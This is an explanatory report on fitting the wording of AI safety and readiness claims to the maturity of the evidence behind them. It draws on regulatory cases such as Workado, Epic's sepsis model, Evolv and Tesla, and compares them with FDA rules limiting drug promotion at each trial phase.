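# Matching AI safety claims to the maturity of their evidence

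## What a safety claim says and what evidence can stand behind it

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system's risk is absent, lies below some level, or has fallen far enough for a stated use. Such claims have become common. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, all of which contain safety claims, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. The evidence behind these claims varies much more than their wording. One developer may have run a few hundred test questions in a laboratory while another has monitored a product in public use for two years, and both may write that their system is safe.

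Drug regulators limit what a manufacturer may say about a drug according to the trials the drug has completed, and aerospace engineers grade a technology by how realistic its tests have been. The wording of an AI safety claim can likewise be matched to the stage its evidence has reached. Claim inflation occurs when the wording goes further than the evidence in strength, scope or certainty.

### The parts of a claim

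The claim "this assistant is safe for patients" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. A complete version would specify the system and its version, the intended use, the harm, the level of risk and the degree of certainty. When a developer leaves one of these out, readers fill it in themselves, often generously.

"This assistant" could mean a language model or the product around it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, argues that the claim should concern the configured system, which includes the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. A model that behaves well alone may behave differently once a clinic connects it to patient records and lets it book appointments. The version matters too, because many products run on a model that another company maintains. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026),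 in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that such a model can change without notice. If the claim names no version, readers will apply test results from March to a model that changed in June.

"For patients" identifies a group of people but not the use, which could range from asking about opening hours to adjusting an insulin dose. Advertising can widen the use further, both in law and in readers' minds. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose to include what the provider writes in promotional and sales material. For medical devices in the US, the Food and Drug Administration's *21 CFR Part 860* similarly directs reviewers to consider conditions of use that the advertising only suggests. An advert that shows a worried parent typing at midnight may therefore bring sick children into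 the claim. People may also use a system in ways that a narrow statement of use excludes. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, asks them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could easily have predicted. For example, some patients will describe chest pain to an assistant even when it tells them it is not for emergencies.

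The claim names no specific harm, so it seems to rule out every harm. Srivastava's method records twelve categories of consequence, including physical safety, privacy, discrimination and psychological harm. Checking the assistant's advice on doses doesn't tell a developer whether it leaks medical records.

Then there is the level of risk. Both the ISO/IEC guide and the AI Act define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is, so "low risk" can describe a frequent nuisance or a rare death. Srivastava breaks the expected loss from a failure, per conversation or other unit of use, into factors:

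expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Suppose the assistant states a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, pharmacists catch nine of every ten such errors, and each remaining error puts a patient in hospital for two days. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.0002 hospital days per conversation, or one day for every 5,000 conversations. Each factor needs its own evidence. Test questions help estimate how often the assistant errs. Estimating how many errors pharmacists miss requires sending deliberate errors past them and counting how many they catch, and estimating the harm from each missed error requires records of what happened to patients. A developer with only test results can estimate the error rate but has to assume the other two factors. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, such as when an accurate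 and reassuring answer leads a patient to put off seeing a doctor. Srivastava treats that harm separately and presents the formula as an accounting identity that has not been shown to forecast losses.

Some claims set the level of safety by comparison, such as the claim that an assistant is "no worse than" a telephone helpline. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems are compared with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. If the helpline was poor, the claim can be true and still give little assurance that the assistant is safe.

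Finally, saying that a system "is" safe gives no margin of error, so the same claim could follow a hundred clean test conversations or a million. The US medical device rules use more careful wording. They require "reasonable assurance" of safety, which allows for some doubt.

With every part filled in, the sentence might read: "Version 4.1 of the assistant, running in our clinics, leads fewer than 1 in 10,000 adults who ask about non-prescription medicines to take a harmful dose (95% confidence)." This is clumsy, but it could be shown to be false. The ISO/IEC guide advises dropping the adjective "safe" wherever it adds no information, as in writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because the public tends to understand it as protection from all hazards.

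### Descriptive, normative and readiness claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues give "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" as an example of a published safety result. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests. On its own, the 94% claim is descriptive, because it records an outcome that anyone with the prompts, the scoring rules and the right version of the model could check. Calling the model "safe enough to release" is normative, because it means judging that outcome against a standard.

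No measurement supplies that standard. The 94% figure doesn't show whether the other 6% matters, which depends on what those prompts request and who is likely to send them. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and bases what is tolerable on the current values of society. Under the US device rules, there is reasonable assurance of safety when the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks, for the intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings. By that definition, the same error rate might be acceptable in a tool for people who have no doctor and unacceptable in one that saves a short walk to the pharmacy. A developer who writes "safe enough" should give the reader a threshold and a reason for it, as well as a number.

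In practice, descriptive and normative claims are hard to separate. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a claim in a research paper is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, to place a model above or below a threshold, or to call its safeguards adequate. They also consider how others are likely to use a claim, regardless of intent, and so they class a HarmBench score as normative in most settings where it matters. These two tests can give different results. A paper that reports a score and recommends nothing is descriptive by the first test, but normative by the second if a ministry is likely to cite the score as grounds for buying the model.

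A readiness claim is a statement that a system is fit for use in a stated setting, with or without supervision. It overlaps with a safety claim but is not the same, since an assistant that declines every question will injure few people but is not fit for use. Readiness also depends on the surroundings, such as who checks the output and how much time they have. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of software that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and an evaluation on stored images showed high accuracy against ophthalmologists' judgement, so the evidence supports a claim about detection. A claim that the software can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic goes further, because image quality and the mix of patients may differ there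 and the photographs leave out clinical context that a doctor would have.

### The four evidence stages

In a test, the developer picks the inputs and records the outputs. In a simulation, the system acts in an artificial version of its real environment, such as a mock ward with scripted patients. Either way, the observer sees how the system behaves on cases that somebody chose or built.

Shadow deployment means running the system on live inputs while withholding its outputs from users, so that the outputs have no effect. In medicine, this is called a silent trial. The operator can compare the system's answers in real cases with what the staff did.

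A bounded pilot is real use within limits on users, place, time or authority. It has monitoring and a stop rule, a condition set in advance under which the operator pauses or ends the pilot. People receive the outputs and act on them, and the operator observes their actions and the results for that group and period. The AI Act has a related legal category, "testing in real-world conditions", and defines a plan for it that covers place, population, duration and monitoring.

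In general use, the system serves everyone the provider offers it to. Observers see what monitoring, complaints and incident reports pick up, which can include rare events and unplanned uses. The AI Act's term for the provider's work of collecting and reviewing this experience is post-market monitoring.

The stages are ordered by realism, and later evidence is not better in every respect. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) points out that a large controlled benchmark may compare systems more precisely than a small deployment does, while the deployment is the better guide to performance elsewhere. A new product also does not inherit the stage its components have reached. *RAIL* (2026) describes an automatic classifier that grades written descriptions of AI projects on a nine-level readiness scale. It identifies the most realistic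 setting with demonstrated evidence, disregards plans, and does not count the maturity of a ready-made model inside the project. By that standard, a clinic's new assistant starts at the lowest level, even if millions of people already use the underlying model.

### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

Even a careful test can fail to support a claim because it measured something else. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory justify a particular reading of a result for a particular purpose. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can therefore support one conclusion and not another.

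*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the same group's policy brief for Stanford University, turns this into a procedure that a non-specialist can follow by asking what the developer is claiming, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. The first question includes whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality such as intelligence, which can only be measured through proxies. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence is needed to connect the two.

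The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They are hard enough that experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. Some developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues set out claims of increasing breadth that somebody might base on such a score:

- The system can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. The score mostly supports this, since experts wrote the questions and the format resembles real examinations.
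- It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, because GPQA has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions.
- It has general reasoning ability. The score largely fails to support this. A developer would have to cover other types of reasoning, compare the results with established reasoning tests, and show success outside science, for instance on logic puzzles.

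The brief acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, and even the narrowest claim is open to some dispute. The brief says GPQA generalises to other graduate-level assessments, but in the longer paper, Salaudeen and colleagues call that unverified until somebody compares GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests.

The brief deals with claims about capability, but its questions are meant to apply to claims about risk as well. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template that helps in applying them, in which a measurement gives the amount of some concept in a population of instances. The HarmBench result gives the rate of refusals in a set of test prompts, while "safe for patients" concerns the rate of harm in patients' conversations. Both the concept and the population have changed between the test and the claim, and each change needs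 its own argument. A test of refusals would miss a patient who receives a wrong dose in reply to an innocent question, because that patient has not sent a harmful prompt.

Researchers have measured such mismatches in medicine. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's leading models on medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 80.9% to 67.6% when the images were removed. On 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without it, where random guessing would give 20%. The likely explanations are memorised questions and statistical cues in the answer options, neither of which would help with a new patient's scan. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4%, largely because it often refused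 to answer. Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may have been the more appropriate response, although the benchmark counted it as failure. They also found real but modest gains from one generation of models to the next under the harder conditions.

A test can also measure the right thing under conditions that are too easy. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared seven models on tidy clinical descriptions and found them nearly indistinguishable. On one task, five of the seven scored 97.5%. When the researchers added irrelevant material of the kind real patients supply, the highest score on a combined index was 7.8 times the lowest. Equal scores on clean cases are therefore poor grounds for treating models as equally ready for a clinic. The 7.8-fold range does not mean that one model was 7.8 times as dangerous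 as another, because the researchers devised the index themselves and it rewards concise answers as well as complete ones.

Evidence gathered closer to real use mainly reduces this last kind of mismatch, between the conditions of the test and those of the claim. It does less to reduce a mismatch of concept. For example, an operator who counts complaints for a year still hasn't measured how often the advice was wrong, because patients who never learn of an error don't complain about it. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim, has to address both mismatches, as do the tables of permitted wording that some researchers have proposed. In many places, companies are already legally expected to hold adequate evidence before they make a factual claim. All of these require a way to decide what a developer is entitled to write about a system's safety or readiness after a test,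 a shadow deployment, a pilot or a period of general use.

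## Cases in which AI claims went beyond their evidence

In each of the six cases below, customers were already using the product when someone challenged its maker's claims. Four ended in settlements, in which the company accepted conditions without a ruling on whether it had done wrong. California's case against Tesla ended in a finding that Tesla has challenged in court. The argument over Epic's sepsis model took place largely in medical journals.

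### Workado's text detector

Workado sells a tool for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Workado also said on its website that the tool was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays.

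In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that Workado's evidence was much narrower than its claim. According to the complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not built or trained the underlying model, whose training material was abstracts of scholarly articles. The complaint also alleged that Workado had not tested whether the tool was as accurate on marketing copy and the other plain writing that its customers usually submit.

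Independent testing on general-purpose text gave the detector an accuracy of about 53%, which the FTC's published analysis describes as the share of non-academic AI-generated text it classified correctly. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but that comparison is a little loose. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss, so a buyer would also need to know how often this one flags human writing.

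The FTC later finalized the settlement. Workado may not advertise how effective its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of the claim.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation listed the model's "area under the curve" as 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

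Epic's figures came from three sites. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why they made the model look more accurate than it was. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could be credited with detecting sepsis that a doctor had already detected.

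Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, using a clinical definition of sepsis and leaving out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

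*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve for the first version of Epic's model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external evaluations. The range Epic gave was accurate for some hospitals but was a poor guide to how the model would perform at another.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients, and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. This time the claim held up. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found scores of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

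Even so, an accurate area under the curve left out information hospitals would want. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation at Michigan. All four health systems had tuned the model, so the results don't apply to hospitals that use it untuned. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

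### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. According to the FTC, the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, and that they were more accurate than metal detectors, with 70% lower labour costs. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, with scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

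The claim needed evidence that the scanners could catch weapons and ignore laptops at the same setting, since a scanner can do either alone by flagging everybody or nobody. Results from a 2021 test at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio, suggested otherwise. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that the scanners missed two small handguns and caught knives only 58% of the time. The FTC also alleged that Evolv had altered an outside organisation's report to remove negative findings.

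In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner into a school, where somebody used it in a stabbing. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023, Evolv introduced a new, more sensitive setting, but told customers that it would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

Evolv settled in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The agreed order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence for any future claim about detection, false alarms or test results. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The order doesn't explain this exclusion, but a school that had tried the scanners for a month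 had some evidence of its own.

### IntelliVision's facial recognition

IntelliVision makes facial recognition software for home security systems. Between 2018 and 2024 it advertised "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces from around the world. It also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and said nobody could fool the system with a photograph.

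The FTC alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its software was free of bias, and adequate support for its claim about the training photographs. The FTC said the training images showed about 100,000 people, and that the company had used software to generate variants of those images. Even training on millions of real faces wouldn't have shown that the software was free of bias, because showing that requires comparing error rates across groups.

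The accuracy claim was the easiest to check, because IntelliVision had submitted its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tests such software and publishes the results. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), the FTC used those results to show that the algorithm was not among the 100 best in December 2023. On bias, the FTC alleged only that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim, so a proper test might have found either a large or a small difference between groups.

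IntelliVision's settlement became final in January 2025 and runs for 20 years. The company must now support any claim about accuracy or bias with competent testing, and record the method, the results, and the number and source of the images and people in each test.

### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies makes software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces called its products "highly accurate" and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which equals 1 per 100,000.

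Pieces developed the metrics behind these figures itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that the company had recently announced its 5.4 millionth inpatient summary. If the claimed rate of severe errors is per summary, there would be fewer than 54 in all of them. If it is per sentence, and a summary has 20 sentences, there could be more than 1,000. A hospital would also need to know what counted as "severe" and who had looked for such errors. Supporting a rate this low requires checking a very large number of outputs.

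A Texas state investigation concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement.

The agreement, reached in September 2024, lasts five years and involved no payment. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

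### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's driver assistance software can steer, brake and change lanes while a driver watches the road. From May 2021, the company's website called these features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the website also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

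The DMV, the state agency that licenses carmakers and dealers, said that cars with these features could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't in December 2025. Tesla's knowledge of how its cars performed on the road was limited to cars with a driver in charge.

Exposing this gap required no new test. The DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023, and an administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found the names misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding but spared the manufacturing licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to act before the dealer suspension would begin. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could either stop using the name "Autopilot" or confirm that its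 cars could operate without active human monitoring.

Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that it would not suspend the company. By then, Tesla's other product was called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla still rejects the finding that its advertising was false, and it asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It said that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem, but a driver who overestimates the car may have no reason to complain until it makes a mistake.

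Some customers have sued Tesla over its self-driving claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider.

### How common the problem is

Cases that reach a regulator are a poor sample, since regulators choose which companies to pursue. A better way to measure claim inflation is to compare all of one company's published figures with what others found. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) did this for Epic's prediction tools. It gathered 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and could pool results for five tools.

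| Epic tool | Area under the curve, from Epic | Pooled external result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

None of the five did better than Epic had reported, though the difference is negligible for deterioration and small for readmission. Some of the larger gaps are partly due to which patients were studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only people with cancer. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82, closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

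For many AI products, outsiders have little published evidence to compare with the claims. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 AI products that analyse eye images and are approved in Europe, Australia or the US. Seven of them (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence of how well they work, and another eight had a single validation study. Of the 131 studies the review found, 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and only 27% reported which version of the model they tested.

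Most of the studies were also at early evidence stages. The software's output affected patients' care in 11 of the 131 (8%), and those 11 covered seven products, all for diabetic eye disease. Ong and colleagues couldn't always tell which of the other studies were silent trials, because the descriptions were too vague.

These figures show that the public evidence is limited, but they don't show that the manufacturers' claims are false. A company may have given a regulator data that it never published. Of the regulators in the review, only the US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of the main trials, and only three of the 36 products had US approval. For most of the others, a hospital can't use public documents to check whether the claims match the evidence.

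### Kinds of inflation and what a stage-based rule would catch

A stage-based rule would limit the wording of a claim according to the most realistic setting in which a company had gathered evidence. Five of the six cases each show a different kind of overstatement, and the rule would have handled some cases much better than others.

| Kind of inflation | Clearest case | Would a stage-based rule catch it? |
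|---|---|---|
| From test to field | Workado | Yes |
| From one site to all | Epic | Partly |
| From average to worst case | Evolv | Only if it restricts words such as "all" at every stage |
| From supervised to unsupervised | Tesla | Only if it treats supervision as part of the use |
| No evidence at all | IntelliVision, on bias | Yes |

Workado is the simplest case. It had no results on its customers' kind of writing, so the rule would have limited it to a claim about tests on academic text. IntelliVision's claim of zero bias would have failed at an earlier step, because the company would have had no evidence to assign to a stage.

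In Epic's case, the effect of the rule depends largely on how it defines a stage. The sepsis model was in general use by 2021, so a rule that defined the stage by how widely a product is used would have allowed the strongest wording. But hospitals can use a product for years without anyone comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes. A rule that defined the stage by where the evidence came from would have limited Epic to claiming 0.76 to 0.83 "at three sites". Even that rule would have missed the problem with the definition of sepsis, because Epic could have applied the same definition in every hospital in the country and kept crediting the model with cases that doctors had already found.

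Evolv's scanners were also in general use, but no amount of further use could have justified the word "all". A thousand schools without a missed weapon would be evidence of a low miss rate, but a single missed knife refutes the claim. "Zero bias" has the same flaw because it must hold even for the group with the highest error rate, and good average accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group.

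Tesla's case is the most awkward for a rule based on stages alone. Its software had been on public roads for years, which is the last stage. But that driving was evidence about a car and an attentive human together, and much of the safety may have come from the human. The rule would have to treat "with supervision" and "without supervision" as separate uses and require evidence for each. Pieces was unclear about a similar distinction when it said in its marketing that its software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Regulators have begun to watch for such claims about other products. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes a law firm's analysis, which found that US states enforcing consumer law generally accept AI as an aid to licensed professionals but scrutinise products whose makers claim to replace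 them.

The dispute over Pieces' error rate doesn't fit any of the five kinds. The software had already written millions of summaries for real hospitals, so a stage-based rule would have given little reason to object to the claim. The disagreement was about what the error rate meant and whether it was right. A clear definition could address the first question and an outside audit the second, and the settlement called for one or the other.

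A stage-based rule also assumes that companies describe their evidence honestly. If the FTC's allegations are right, the rule would not by itself have revealed that "millions of faces" were about 100,000 people, or that somebody had edited a test report. In all six cases, outsiders challenged the company's claims: university researchers, independent testers, state officials or a school that had found a knife. If companies could grade their own evidence, outsiders would still have to challenge the claims, usually after the product was on sale.

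## How drug regulation limits what may be said at each trial phase

In all six cases, the product was on sale before anyone challenged the claims about it. US drug law reverses that order by requiring a company to test a new drug in people and show the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it may sell the drug or advertise it as safe or effective. The trials are better known, but the limits on advertising matter just as much for a comparison with AI.

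### What each phase can support

A new drug is first tested in test tubes and animals. Before testing it in people, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the drug) must apply to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) divides the human trials before approval into three phases, which usually run in order but may overlap. A fourth phase can follow once the drug is on sale. The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017), a report on products that did well in phase 2 and badly in phase 3, describes what each phase is for.

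| Stage | Who takes the drug | What investigators measure | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Nobody | Effects in test tubes and animals | Starting trials in people |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients | How the body processes the drug; side effects as the dose rises | The design of a phase 2 trial |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs of benefit, often in laboratory values; common short-term side effects | A decision on whether to run phase 3 |
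| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients, more like the eventual users | How patients feel, function and survive, over a longer period | A judgement of benefit against risk, and the text of the label |
| Phase 4 | Patients after approval | Effects in wider use | Revised prescribing advice and new warnings |

Sponsors use the early phases mostly to decide whether and how to run another trial. Phase 1 is too small to rule out much. If a drug seriously harms 1 in every 1,000 people who take it, a trial that gives it to 80 people has about an 8% chance of including at least one such case, while a trial that gives it to 3,000 has a 95% chance. Phase 2 is larger, but sponsors generally choose patients who have no other disease that might obscure the drug's effect, and many of the eventual users will be sicker than these patients.

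The amount of evidence behind a phase number varies. Sponsors sometimes combine phases 1 and 2, or skip phase 2 when they already understand the drug well. A drug with a dramatic benefit may need only a small final trial, while one that prevents a rare event needs a large one. Tests of medical devices often don't follow the phases at all.

### The ban on promotion before approval

While a drug is in trials, the Code of Federal Regulations bars its sponsor, and anyone acting for the sponsor, from representing it "in a promotional context" as safe or effective for the use under study. The sponsor also may not sell the drug commercially or test the market for it. The sponsor needs the FDA's permission to charge trial participants, and may then recover only its direct costs. The package must carry a caution that the law limits the drug to investigational use.

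The ban allows "the full exchange of scientific information", including reports of findings in the general press. A sponsor may publish its phase 2 results in a journal and explain them to a newspaper, but it may not use them to promote the drug. The distinction resembles that between reporting that a model refused 94% of harmful prompts and calling the model safe enough to release. Whether a statement is lawful depends on its setting as well as its wording, so a sentence allowed in a scientific talk may be unlawful at a stand in the exhibition hall.

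The ban on promoting an unapproved drug is as strict in phase 3 as in phase 1. Finishing a phase lets a sponsor move on to the next trial and gives it more findings to publish, but it does not loosen the limits on advertising. Drug law loosens them in one large step, at approval, whereas a graded scheme for AI claims would have several steps.

A similar rule covers medical devices, which in US law include much of the AI software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of promotion and other practices* (1980) bars sponsors from promoting an investigational device before approval or representing it as safe or effective for the purpose under study. If the data show that approval cannot be justified for a device in the highest risk class, the sponsor must promptly end the study. Unlike the drug rule, the device rule does not explicitly protect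 scientific exchange.

### The FDA's letter to Alar Pharmaceuticals

In May 2026, Alar Pharmaceuticals had a stand at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in San Francisco. Its display and brochure described ALA-3000, a slow-release ketamine injection for depression that has resisted other treatments. An FDA representative saw both in the exhibition hall.

On 21 August, the FDA wrote to Alar that these materials promoted an investigational drug as safe and effective. The brochure appeared to indicate that the drug had been through phase 1 trials only. Among the statements the FDA objected to were:

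- "No abuse signals"
- "No overall sedative, dissociative, psychosis-like side effects"
- "Potentially eliminates the mandatory ≥2-hour post-dose on-site monitoring" that other ketamine treatments require

Ketamine is a controlled substance with known risks of abuse, sedation and slowed breathing. A phase 1 trial usually has a few dozen closely monitored participants, who have little opportunity to abuse any drug, so "no abuse signals" in a brochure could lead doctors to conclude wrongly that the drug lacks the risk. The FDA did not accuse Alar of misreporting its trials in the letter, and perhaps no participant showed signs of abuse. The FDA listed the third statement with the rest even though it included the word "potentially". Alar also did not state on its display that the drug was investigational, and the display stood near others for approved products.

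A drug's labelling must give directions that a layperson could follow safely, which is impossible for a drug that needs a doctor's supervision. Investigational drugs are exempt from this requirement, but only while their sponsors obey the trial rules, including the ban on promotion. The FDA said that Alar had broken the ban, so the exemption did not apply and the drug was "misbranded", which is illegal.

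The FDA asked Alar to reply within 15 working days with a list of similar materials and a plan for withdrawing them, but imposed no penalty. Such letters are rare. In *OPDP's Latest Reminder on Preapproval Promotion*, Wicks, Levy and Wasserstein (2026) note that the FDA's drug advertising office had not sent one about promotion before approval since February 2022. They add that FDA reviewers who have seen exaggerated claims may insist on a narrower label or stronger warnings, and that competitors can sue the sponsor for false advertising. Because the letters are so rare, much of the pressure to follow the rule probably comes from these other risks.

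### What approval allows a company to claim

To approve a drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works and must find that its benefits outweigh its risks for the labelled use. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, which requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims under the conditions of use in its labelling. A well-controlled investigation compares the drug with a placebo, another treatment or some other reference, and uses methods such as random assignment to separate the drug's effect from natural recovery and biased observation.

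The statute therefore requires evidence for each particular claim, and an approved drug can lack the evidence for a closely related one. In 2009, the FDA approved Qutenza, a skin patch containing the substance that makes chillies hot, for nerve pain after shingles. Researchers also tried it for nerve pain caused by HIV, and most of the 12 patients in a pilot study reported significant relief. Two later trials, with 800 patients in total, compared the patch with one too weak to work but strong enough to irritate the skin, so that patients couldn't tell which they had. Only the first trial found significant relief. In 2012, an FDA advisory committee agreed that there was no substantial evidence that Qutenza worked for HIV pain.

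US law lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, so approval of a further use mainly changes what the manufacturer may claim.

### From two trials to one

The FDA traditionally expected two successful pivotal trials, the kind meant to settle whether a drug works, before approval. In February 2026, two of its leaders announced that one would be the new default, provided that other evidence supported it. The statute did not change, since it has allowed the FDA to accept a single trial with "confirmatory evidence" since 1997. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with just one pivotal trial.

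Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, explain the statistical case for two trials before arguing against it. By the usual standard, a drug with no effect has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck. To pass two, it has to be lucky twice:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000

They answer that companies now understand a drug's biology before the final trial, so they seldom test inert substances. Repeating a trial doesn't fix a poor design, and each trial costs $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for a second trial in some cases, such as when it is unclear how a drug works.

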